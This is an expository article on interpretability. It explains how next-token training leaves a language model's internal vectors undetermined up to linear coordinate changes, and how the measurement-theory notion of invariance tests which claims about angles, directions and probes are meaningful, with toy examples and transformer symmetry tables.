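# Interpretability claims that depend on an unidentified basis or metric

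## What does next-token training leave undetermined?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internals. In a large language model, those internals are mostly vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model computes from the text so far. Many of the researchers' claims about these models are therefore about vectors. They might claim that one number in the list tracks a particular topic, or that the directions for two unrelated concepts are at right angles.

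Training a language model to predict the next word does not settle all of these claims, because the training objective scores only the model's output probabilities. Different sets of internal vectors can produce exactly the same probabilities, and a claim that holds for one set may fail for another. In the last layer, the freedom to change the vectors without changing the probabilities always includes every invertible linear change of coordinates, and under certain conditions it includes little else.

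### From vectors to probabilities

A vector of d numbers represents an arrow in d-dimensional space. The numbers are the arrow's coordinates in a basis, which is the set of axes used to measure it. The same arrow has different coordinates in a different basis. A model's native basis is the one in which the computer stores its vectors, and d is the model's width.

Measuring lengths and angles requires a metric, or inner product, which is a rule that turns two vectors from the same space into a number. The Euclidean metric multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so (2, 1) and (1, 1) give 2 + 1 = 3. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Any symmetric matrix M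 defines a metric, v·(Mw), if v·(Mv) is positive for every nonzero v. Changing M changes the lengths of vectors and can change which vectors are at right angles.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, x, its final layer computes a context vector λ(x). For every token y in its vocabulary it also stores a token vector γ(y). (The literature calls these embeddings and unembeddings, and some papers write f and g for λ and γ.) The number λ(x)·γ(y) is the token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

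p(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over all tokens y′.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows that decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, fit this form. A model that adds a fixed bias to each logit also fits, because an extra coordinate equal to 1 in every context vector can absorb the bias.

The dot product in the formula pairs a context vector with a token vector, which belong to two separate spaces. It never compares two context vectors or two token vectors, so it needs no metric, even though it looks like the Euclidean one.

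### Two models with the same predictions

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the freedom down explicitly. Take any invertible d × d matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The new logit is the old one plus a leftover term:

(A⁻ᵀλ(x))·(Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x)·γ(y) + (A⁻ᵀλ(x))·β.

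In the first part, A and its inverse cancel. The leftover term depends on the context but not on the token, so it raises every logit by the same amount and the softmax cancels it. Every next-token probability is therefore unchanged in every context. Models are equivalent if they give the same next-token probabilities in every context. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for all equivalent models. The choice of A and β leaves a lot of freedom, with about 590,000 adjustable numbers between them for the smallest GPT-2 model, whose width is 768.

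For example, suppose a two-dimensional toy model has a vocabulary of four words: "king", "queen", and their French counterparts "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues use these words to illustrate two concepts, gender and language. Suppose some text has the context vector (2, 1). Let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], a shear that sends (a, b) to (a + b, b), and let β be zero. The matching A⁻ᵀ sends (a, b) to (a, b − a), so the context vector becomes (2, −1).

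| Token | Original model, context (2, 1) | Sheared model, context (2, −1) | Logit in both | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.03 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.24 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.64 |

For "reine", the original model computes 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and the sheared model computes 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. For any other context vector (a, b), both models also give the four words the same logits, 0, a, b and a + b, so no test of their predictions can distinguish them. Yet the arrows from "king" to "queen" and from "king" to "roi" meet at 90 degrees in the original model and at 45 degrees in the sheared one.

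### Why there is little else to vary

The symmetry shows that training leaves at least a linear change of coordinates undetermined. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under one condition, the vectors of two equivalent models can differ only by such a change. This property is called linear identifiability.

Their proof is short. Take two models, with vectors λ, γ and λ′, γ′, that give the same probabilities. For any two tokens the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both, and in that ratio the softmax denominator cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

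(γ′(y₁) − γ′(y₂))·λ′(x) = (γ(y₁) − γ(y₂))·λ(x).

The difference vectors for d such pairs of tokens form the columns of a matrix L for one model and L′ for the other. The d equations then become L′ᵀλ′(x) = Lᵀλ(x). If L′ is invertible, λ′(x) = L′⁻ᵀLᵀλ(x), where the matrix L′⁻ᵀLᵀ is the same for every text. In the toy case, the differences queen − king and roi − king are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so L is the identity matrix. L′ for the sheared model is A, so λ′ = A⁻ᵀλ.

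The matrices are invertible under a condition called diversity. In Marconato and colleagues' version, the context vectors must span the whole space, and so must the differences between each token vector and a reference token's vector. If two equivalent models have the same width and one satisfies this condition, an invertible matrix maps one model's context vectors to the other's, and its inverse transpose does the same for the token differences. The inverse transpose relates only the differences because the shift β can move all the token vectors together.

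Both halves of the condition are necessary. If (2, 1) were the toy model's only context vector, moving "reine" from (1, 1) to (0, 3) would leave its logit at 3, even though no linear map moves that word while keeping the other three in place. A second context vector, such as (0, 1), rules out the move.

Marconato and colleagues give a counterexample for the token side, with three tokens at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The differences between these token vectors all lie along the second axis, so the first coordinate of a context vector adds the same amount to every logit and doesn't affect the predictions. Their second model keeps the same token vectors but adds a cosine term to that first coordinate. The two models make identical predictions, but no linear map relates their context vectors.

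Diversity requires at least d + 1 tokens, and language models have far more. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider the condition easy to satisfy, noting that GPT-2 has roughly 50,000 tokens and a width on the order of a thousand. A large vocabulary does not guarantee diversity, since 50,000 vectors could all lie in one plane, but Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly initialised vectors have probability zero of falling into such an arrangement.

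### Models of different widths

A more general theorem by Marconato and colleagues covers models that fail the diversity condition and pairs of models with different widths. A context vector may have a component whose inner product with every token difference is zero, and a token difference may have a component whose inner product with every context vector is zero. Neither component can affect a probability. The theorem applies to what remains after both are removed, and Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of what remains the model's effective complexity.

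Two models of any widths then give the same probabilities if and only if they have the same effective complexity and two matching invertible linear maps, one for the context vectors and one for the token differences, relate their remaining parts and preserve every dot product.

Training does not constrain the parts that drop out of the predictions. If the toy model had a third dimension in which every token vector had coordinate 0, each context vector could have any coordinate there, chosen separately for every text, without changing the predictions. This is why Park and colleagues write that training identifies the token vectors "at best" up to an invertible affine map, which is a linear map plus a shift. Marconato and colleagues separate the active parts with orthogonal projections, which use the Euclidean metric, but the choice of metric does not affect which directions matter. A direction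 in the context space matters exactly when some token difference has a nonzero pairing with it.

### How far the theorems reach

Anyone can apply a matrix A to the last layer of a trained model and obtain different vectors with identical predictions. This symmetry holds even where the theorems' conditions fail, because the theorems need those conditions only for the converse, that models with identical predictions differ by *no more* than such a matrix.

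The converse concerns the final layer, because the argument starts from logits that are linear in the context vector. Earlier layers reach the logits through further nonlinear processing. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four released sizes of GPT-2 and measured how nearly linear maps relate the models' vectors. The last layers were much more strongly related than three earlier ones. (They first reduced each set of vectors to its directions of greatest variance, a step that itself depends on the metric.)

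In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) have since proved an approximate result for intermediate layers. If the later part of the network stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and its outputs are fully determined, then the intermediate vectors of two optimally trained models agree up to a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift) and an error proportional to √(2L + L²).

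This looks stronger than the result for the last layer, because a rigid motion preserves angles. The extra strength comes from the assumption, which is stated in terms of distances and so already includes a metric. If the rest of a network preserved distances exactly, it would have to stretch some distances by a factor of about 1.6 to undo the toy shear, so a tight bound on L would exclude the sheared model from the start. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, but they cite evidence that common regularisation techniques push networks towards it.

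The theorems also assume that the models share a vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that something similar holds for models with different vocabularies on the tokens they have in common. The theorems only relate two models to each other, so they don't show that learned vectors match the true factors behind the data. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) stress in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that showing this is a separate task, and their own proof of such a match needs assumptions about how the data arose.

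### Models that only nearly agree

The most serious limit is that the theorems require two models to assign exactly the same probabilities. Separately trained models would do so if both reproduced the true distribution of text, but Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they can. A model of fixed width can express only some distributions. The exponential in the softmax also gives every possible sequence a nonzero probability, including sequences that never occur in real text.

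Whether near-agreement in the predictions guarantees a nearly linear relation between the vectors depends on how one measures agreement. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average penalty in log-probability for using one model's predictions in place of the other's. Next-token training in effect minimises this divergence.

Nielsen et al. (2025) proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when their vectors are far from linearly related. They start from a model whose token vectors all have the same length and whose context vectors each point mainly towards one token. A second model shuffles the token vectors among the tokens and moves each context vector along with its favoured token. Both models put most of the probability on the same token in each context, but tokens and contexts have different neighbours in the two models. As the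 token vectors grow longer, each favoured token gets nearly all the probability and the divergence approaches zero, while the context vectors stay where they are. In a simulation, lengthening the token vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. A score that is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none stayed at about 0.001 or below.

The KL divergence between two models weights their disagreement about each token by the token's probability, so disagreements about tokens that both models give almost no probability barely affect it. But the positions of those tokens affect the geometry as much as the positions of any others.

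Something similar happens in practice, at least in small models. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice, with two-dimensional vectors, and got test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one run the images of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The linear score was 0.55. However, the divergence between the two runs was above 1, so they performed about equally well without making nearly the same predictions. In other experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were more alike.

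A stricter measure of agreement between two models can guarantee that their vectors are approximately linearly related. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) centre each model's logits so that they sum to zero, then average the squared differences between the two models' logits over contexts. The guarantee holds when this logit distance is small relative to how much the logits vary in every active direction.

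They also show that a small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance if no token's probability falls below some floor τ, but the conversion factor is 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million and the bound is informative only when the divergence is extremely small.

The same paper tests the consequence on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The models classified images of birds, and a linear classifier could also read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's vectors with 92% accuracy. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence matched the teacher on the class labels, at 93% against 91%, but the attributes could be read from their vectors with only 6% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, that accuracy was 72 to 75%. The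 experiment used image models with ten-dimensional vectors, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work.

There is less direct evidence for language models, but it is somewhat more reassuring. Nelson and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and fitted the best map from one run's vectors to the other's. The average error, as a share of the diameter of the cloud of vectors, was 0.131 for a general linear map, 0.150 for a rigid motion with rescaling, and 0.219 for a reordering of the coordinates. They describe the linear fit as excellent, though the image autoencoders in the same comparison reached 0.036 and 0.048. The small gap between 0.131 and 0.150 suggests that the two runs differ mostly by a rotation. The symmetry would allow them to differ much more, and the training objective alone cannot explain why they don't.

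## When is a claim about a representation meaningful?

Some transformations change a model's vectors without changing its predictions, but they affect only some claims about the vectors. A claim is meaningful, or invariant, relative to a class of transformations if every transformation in the class preserves its truth value.

The toy model has an example of each kind. The right angle between the arrows from "king" to "queen" and from "king" to "roi" is not invariant, because the shear changes it. The arrow from "king" to "queen" equals the arrow from "roi" to "reine", and this equality is invariant. Both arrows are (1, 0) in both models, and they stay equal for any A and β, because a linear map sends equal arrows to equal arrows and a shift doesn't change arrows.

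The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the classifier that takes them as input. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 means identical lists.

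### Temperatures and masses

The test comes from measurement theory. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of scale, which differ in how far one can change the numbers without defeating their purpose.

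Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, have different units and zero points. A temperature of 20 °C has twice the value of 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the two are 68 and 50 degrees, so "twice as hot" is meaningless on such scales. A ratio of temperature differences is meaningful because it is the same on both scales. The rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice the rise from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

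Stevens arranged the scales so that each class of permitted changes contains the next. A larger class leaves fewer statistics intact. The middle item in a ranking stays in the middle under any change that preserves order, but an item at the mean is guaranteed to stay at the mean only under linear changes.

The philosopher Patrick Suppes tied meaningfulness to truth values. His example in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959) is the statement that the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶, which nobody can assess without knowing the unit. The statement that the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth, however, is true in every unit. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) defines a statement about measured numbers as meaningful exactly when no permitted change of scale can change its truth value.

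Suppes and Zinnes also considered fixing the problem by naming the scale. "Today is 1.1 times as hot as yesterday, in Fahrenheit" is true or false, but it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of scale. If the choice were not arbitrary, they argue, some meteorological experiment would distinguish Fahrenheit from centigrade. Similarly, naming the stored coordinates in the toy model gives the claim that the angle is right a truth value, but no experiment on the model's predictions could distinguish those coordinates from the sheared ones.

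The test applies to a whole statement rather than to each operation behind it. For example, comparing the average temperatures of January and February is meaningful even though it involves adding temperatures, while saying that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's is meaningless. A calculation can therefore use the Euclidean metric and still reach an invariant conclusion, as in the theorem on effective complexity.

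### The object and the procedure

A temperature is a single reading, whereas an interpretability result usually comes out of several steps, and any of them can introduce a dependence on coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, therefore ask researchers to specify four things:

- the group G of transformations that count as mere changes of description (a group is a class of transformations that one can combine and undo);
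- the kind of object the claim is about, such as a vector, a line or a subspace;
- the procedure F that produces the object from the model's vectors;
- the property P that the claim ascribes to the object.

For a representation φ and any transformation g in the group, they require

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m).

The first condition, equivariance, requires that changing coordinates and then running the procedure gives the same object as running the procedure and then transforming the result. The second requires that an object m has the property exactly when the transformed object does. Together they guarantee that the final claim is invariant. They are slightly stronger than invariance requires because researchers often reuse the intermediate object in further analyses.

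Two procedures can both produce a concept direction and still differ in equivariance. One common procedure averages the vectors of texts that have some property, averages those of texts that lack it, and subtracts the second average from the first. If every vector h becomes Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix, the shift t cancels and the difference of means v becomes Av.

Another way is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. If the vectors have variance 4 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second, and no correlation, PCA returns the first axis. Stretching the second axis by a factor of 3 raises its variance to 9, so PCA then returns the second axis, even though the stretch leaves the first unchanged. Both procedures produce a direction, but PCA is equivariant only under transformations that preserve the order of the variances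 in all directions, such as rotations and uniform scaling.

Some procedures fail even under rotations. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examined a standard method for deciding how many principal components to keep. The method shuffles each coordinate separately across the tokens of a text, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled data. A rotation leaves the variances of the components unchanged but mixes the coordinates, so the shuffled data provide a different benchmark.

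Karasan rotated the internal vectors of five language models in ways that left their outputs unchanged. In a version of the experiment that isolates the benchmark's effect, the component count changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The count was also an input to decisions about whether a retrieved text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. The rotations reversed a median of 26% of these decisions, while repeating the shuffle with a new random seed reversed none. The component count therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the model.

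### Vectors that move and vectors that read

Naming the object also helps prevent confusion between two kinds of vector that a computer stores as a list of d numbers. A displacement is a step from one point to another, such as the arrow from "king" to "queen" or a steering vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations. A reading vector, such as the weights of a probe, maps each vector in the space to a number.

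If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of the space, a displacement v becomes Av. A reading vector w must then become A⁻ᵀw to keep every reading the same, since (A⁻ᵀw)·(Av) = w·v. A probe with a constant term can also absorb a shift. Context vectors and token differences are related in this way because the softmax formula uses their dot product.

In the toy model, the reading vector w = (1, 0) detects gender, giving 1 for "queen" and "reine" and 0 for "king" and "roi". The displacement v from "king" to "queen" is also (1, 0), so the reading vector seems to point along the concept direction. After the shear, v is still (1, 0), but w becomes (1, −1). It still gives 1 for "queen" and "reine", now at (1, 0) and (2, 1), and 0 for the other two. The coordinates of w and v are now 45 degrees apart, but their pairing w·v is still 1.

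Yao and colleagues prove that the only consistent rule for converting a reading vector alone into a displacement is the useless one that always returns zero. A consistent rule f must satisfy f(A⁻ᵀw) = Af(w) for every invertible A. Take w = (1, 0) and the matrices A = [[1, 0], [c, e]], where c is any number and e is any nonzero number. For all of these matrices, A⁻ᵀw = w, so f(w) must equal Af(w). If f(w) = (p, q), then Af(w) = (p, cp + eq), and the second coordinate equals q for every c and e only if p and q are both 0. A similar argument works in every dimension above one.

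A metric M supplies the missing rule by matching w to the displacement M⁻¹w, whose inner product under M with any vector equals the reading that w gives for it. Researchers who use a probe's weights as a steering vector are in effect choosing the Euclidean metric, for which M is the identity. This choice is consistent under rotations, where A⁻ᵀ = A. If A also scales everything up by a factor s, displacements grow by s while reading vectors shrink by s, so they still match in direction but not in length.

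Data can also supply a rule. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain scans, because the classifier's weights do not directly show the underlying activity. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses Haufe and colleagues' conversion, which multiplies the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. The result transforms as a displacement, because Σ becomes AΣAᵀ and w becomes A⁻ᵀw, so their product becomes (AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw) = AΣw. This is consistent with the theorem because Σw depends on the data as well as on w. A different sample of inputs would generally give a different displacement for the same classifier.

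### An audit of common quantities

Yao and colleagues sorted the quantities that interpretability researchers use by the largest of three nested groups of transformations that leaves each quantity unchanged. Affine maps combine any invertible linear map with a shift. Similarities allow only rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts, and isometries are similarities without the scaling. The table gives a selection from their audit.

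| Largest group | Quantities it preserves | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps | Rank and span of centred vectors; whether one subspace contains another; the dimension of their intersection | Linear relations only |
| Similarities | Cosines, angles and right angles between directions; leading principal subspace; nearest neighbours | A metric, up to overall scale |
| Isometries | Lengths and distances; the size of a steering edit; the error in reconstructing a vector | A metric with a fixed unit |

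The cosines in the table are between directions, such as difference vectors. Unless the analyst subtracts the mean first, a shift can change the cosine between two raw activation vectors, because it moves them relative to the origin. Karasan's component count does not belong in any row, because even an isometry can change it.

For the last layer, the first row is the relevant one because of the theorem on linear identifiability. Using quantities from the other two rows requires a further reason to privilege some metric. This matters for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions or other linear structures. Yao and colleagues point out that none of its usual formulations needs a metric, while much of the evidence for it consists of cosines, variances and lengths.

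### How large should the group be?

An analyst can make any claim pass the invariance test by shrinking the group of permitted transformations. If the group contains only the identity, which changes nothing, even "the third coordinate is 0.7" is invariant. The same problem arises in measurement theory. Suppes (2006), in *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness*, a review of a book by the psychologist Louis Narens, notes that some axiom systems for probability have no symmetry except the identity. Invariance alone would make everything in those systems meaningful, so Narens also asks whether one can define a concept from the theory's basic terms.

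Yao and colleagues concede that passing the test is not informative by itself. They instead measure a claim's strength by the largest group of coordinate changes under which it holds. This group must include at least every coordinate change that the network's architecture allows without affecting its outputs.

This ranks claims well when one group contains the other, as in the table, but not all groups are nested. The claim that coordinate 5 is positive for legal texts stays true if each axis is stretched by its own positive factor, but can become false if the axes rotate. A cosine stays the same under rotation but can change under such stretching. Neither claim is stronger than the other, and choosing between the groups requires knowing which changes leave the model the same in the relevant sense.

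If the group is very large, the claims that hold under every transformation in it may be true of almost any model. When n texts have linearly independent vectors, which is possible whenever n is no greater than the width, some invertible matrix maps those vectors to any other n independent vectors of that width. Kornblith et al. (2019) concluded in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish any two such representations. For the smallest GPT-2, whose width is 768, the score could need more than 768 texts to be meaningful. A linear probe has the same weakness, since it can fit any labels on n independent vectors.

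Kornblith and colleagues preferred similarity scores that ignore only rotations and uniform scaling, partly because training is sensitive to other linear maps. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also gives an argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps, which is that the next linear layer can undo any of them, so the network behaves as before.

Allowing nonlinear maps makes the problem worse. To argue that a network implements an algorithm, some researchers find a map from the network's internal vectors to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. They obtained a perfect match even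 for language models with random weights, on the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. A claim based on such a map stays true under any invertible recoding of the vectors, because the map can be changed to undo the recoding, but it is also true of networks that cannot do the task.

We can therefore separate three verdicts. In the toy model, the right angle between gender and language is *not invariant*. The existence of a probe with a constant term that gives 1 for "queen" and 0 for "roi" is *invariant but uninformative*, because such a probe exists whenever the two vectors differ. The equality of the arrows from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine" is *invariant and informative*. Most arrangements of four vectors lack this property, and it implies that the odds of "queen" against "king" equal the odds of "reine" against "roi" in every context. For the context vector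 (2, 1), both are about 7.4 to 1.

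## Do architecture and training narrow the freedom?

One objection to the invariance test is that researchers usually study a single network whose weights they have, rather than a whole class of equivalent models. Anyone can check the angle between two of that network's vectors, so it seems irrelevant that another network with the same predictions would have a different angle.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angle is a fact, but a fact about one set of weights and the procedure that produced them. Most researchers want to say something more general. A claim about a representation can have any of four targets, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

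- The model's predictions. The claim must hold for every equivalent model, whatever its architecture, which takes a proof.
- The function as one architecture computes it. The claim must hold for every setting of that architecture's weights that computes the same function. Checking this requires a list of the architecture's symmetries.
- The outcome of a training procedure. The claim must hold for most networks that the procedure produces, so someone has to repeat the training with different random seeds.
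- One particular set of weights. A single measurement is enough.

In the toy model, gender and language are at right angles in the original weights, but the predictions don't determine that angle. Whether the right angle holds for the two targets in between depends on the architecture and the training.

Claims about one set of weights can still be useful. Engineers often round a model's weights and activations to save memory, and how much this harms the model depends on the coordinates. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method that reduces the harm by rotating some of the model's internal vectors without changing the function it computes. But if two copies of a network behave identically and the angles between corresponding vectors differ, those angles alone can't explain the behaviour.

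### The symmetries of a transformer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token's vector separately. Every layer reads the stream through one or more matrices and adds its output to the stream through another.

If the layers only read from and wrote to the stream through matrices, its coordinates would be as free as those of the last layer. One could multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by an invertible matrix S, and every matrix that reads from it by S⁻¹, without changing any output. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, as a step towards showing what an outsider cannot learn from a model's outputs.

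Modern transformers also normalise the stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, rescales a vector x of width d to length √d and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. An analyst can fold the gains into the matrix that comes next, so that only the rescaling remains:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / |x|.

A rotation R preserves lengths, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x), and the next matrix can undo R. A shear changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so no single matrix can undo it after RMSNorm. The freedom therefore shrinks from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections. For a width of 4,096, this only halves the number of free parameters, from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million, but the remaining transformations preserve every angle between vectors in the stream.

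The rotation must be the same in every layer, because the residual stream adds the layers' outputs together. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) lists the matrices that must change together and tests the result on a small, randomly initialised transformer. A shared rotation left the model's predictions essentially unchanged, while rotating each matrix independently changed them substantially. LayerNorm, another common normalisation method, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Carlini and colleagues show that the rotation must then also preserve or reverse the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

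Attention heads allow more freedom. A head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token it can attend to, and it uses them only through the dot product q·k. Replacing q with Λq and k with Λ⁻ᵀk, for any invertible matrix Λ, preserves this dot product and leaves the residual stream unchanged. Cosines between keys can therefore be arbitrary even when cosines in the same layer's residual stream are well defined.

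Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many models use, restricts this freedom. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the matrix Λ must be compatible with all of these rotations. Yao and colleagues show that if each pair rotates at its own rate, Λ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, likewise finds that a head of width D goes from D² free parameters to D, or from 16,384 to 128 for a head of width 128. Cosines between keys are still arbitrary because the pairs can have different scale factors. Query heads that share one set of keys must also share one Λ.

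A head also computes value vectors, averages them across tokens and multiplies the average by an output matrix. These steps are linear, so the values can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the head's output, as long as the output matrix is multiplied by the inverse. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that position encoding does not affect this freedom.

MLP layers are different because they apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, or neuron, separately. One can reorder the neurons without changing the layer's output, but generally can't mix them. If the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one can also multiply a neuron's input weights by any c > 0 and divide its output weights by c, since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that this rescaling fails for GELU, a smoother function.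 It works in SwiGLU, a newer design that multiplies a nonlinear gate by a linear term, but only for the linear term.

| Site | Changes that preserve the function | Cosines preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | One rotation or reflection shared by all layers | Yes |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix for each head | No |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | A rotation and a scale factor for each pair of coordinates | No |
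| Values | Any invertible matrix for each head | No |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Reordering, and a positive factor for each neuron | No |
| MLP neurons with GELU | Reordering | Yes |

Whole attention heads can also be swapped (*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a 2025 survey). A list of symmetries like this is useful for testing claims only if nothing important is missing. According to *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), Wang and Wang have fully characterised the symmetries of standard transformers, with and without rotary encoding.

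### Normalisation at the last layer

The symmetries show which changes an architecture allows. At the last layer, linear identifiability makes it possible to show that it allows no others.

Take two equivalent models of width d that satisfy the diversity condition and end in RMSNorm, with the gains folded into the token vectors. Linear identifiability gives λ′(x) = Bλ(x) for some invertible B, where B = A⁻ᵀ in the earlier notation. Because of the normalisation, λ(x) and λ′(x) both have squared length d. Therefore

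λ(x)ᵀ(BᵀB − I)λ(x) = 0 for every text x.

The matrix BᵀB − I is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, and each text supplies one linear equation for them. If d(d + 1)/2 of these equations are independent, every entry must be zero. Then BᵀB = I, so B is a rotation or reflection. It follows that B⁻ᵀ = B, so A = B and AᵀA = I as well. Both models therefore have the same cosines between context vectors and between token differences.

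The toy model shows why the texts must be so varied. Suppose its context vectors lie on a circle of radius √5. The shear changes a context vector (a, b) to (a, b − a), so it sends (2, 1) to (2, −1) and leaves (0, √5) where it is. Both vectors stay on the circle. They span the plane, which is enough for linear identifiability, but they don't rule out the shear. A third vector, (1, 2), rules it out because the shear moves it to (1, 1), inside the circle. If the toy model had these three context vectors and a final RMSNorm, the sheared model would not fit the architecture, and the right angle would be preserved.

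For a width of 4,096, the argument needs about 8.4 million texts. Language models can take far more texts than that as input, but a large number of texts doesn't guarantee that the equations are independent.

In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) checked the corresponding reconstruction on an artificial model of width 64. Khilar recovered the token matrix from the logits, and a rotation aligned it with the original to within rounding error. This rotation cannot be recovered, because Carlini and colleagues' symmetry gives a model with identical outputs for every rotation. AᵀA = I is therefore the strongest possible result for RMSNorm.

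The argument depends on several conditions, the first of which is diversity. If some direction had no effect on the logits, any share of a context vector's length could lie in that direction, and the part that affects the predictions would no longer have constant length. The context vectors may also fail to span the space. For GPT-2 Small, Carlini and colleagues found an effective width of 757 instead of 768. The argument can still work within a smaller space, but it doesn't cover the directions that the model doesn't use.

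Folding in the gains is also essential. Suppose the gains are 1 and 2, and two context vectors point along the two axes after normalisation. The gains turn them into multiples of (1, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles. If the model's stream is rotated by 45 degrees and the other weights are adjusted to preserve the function, the gains instead turn the two vectors into multiples of (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which are 53 degrees apart. Cosines computed from the stored vectors, after the gains, can therefore differ between two models that compute the same function.

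In practice, RMSNorm also adds a small constant ε to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This puts the vectors slightly inside the sphere, so the angles are only approximately fixed. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the corresponding surface to the outputs of a real language model with a million parameters. They recovered the last layer's rotation, stretch and offset accurately, with a slight, consistent error that they attribute to ε.

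### What does a fixed angle mean?

The derivation fixes the angles only for a given architecture. If a designer inserted an extra trainable matrix between the final normalisation and the token vectors, the new architecture could make all the same predictions. But the matrix could turn the sphere into any ellipsoid, which would restore the full linear freedom.

We can describe the angles without naming the architecture by using the metric that makes all context vectors equally long. If the context vectors are varied enough, only one metric does this, up to scale, and under it gender and language are still at right angles in the sheared model. Finlayson and colleagues show that the output probabilities are enough to find the ellipsoid on which these vectors lie, at least for small models. The predictions therefore determine this metric when it exists, but they don't show that it is the right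 one for comparing concepts.

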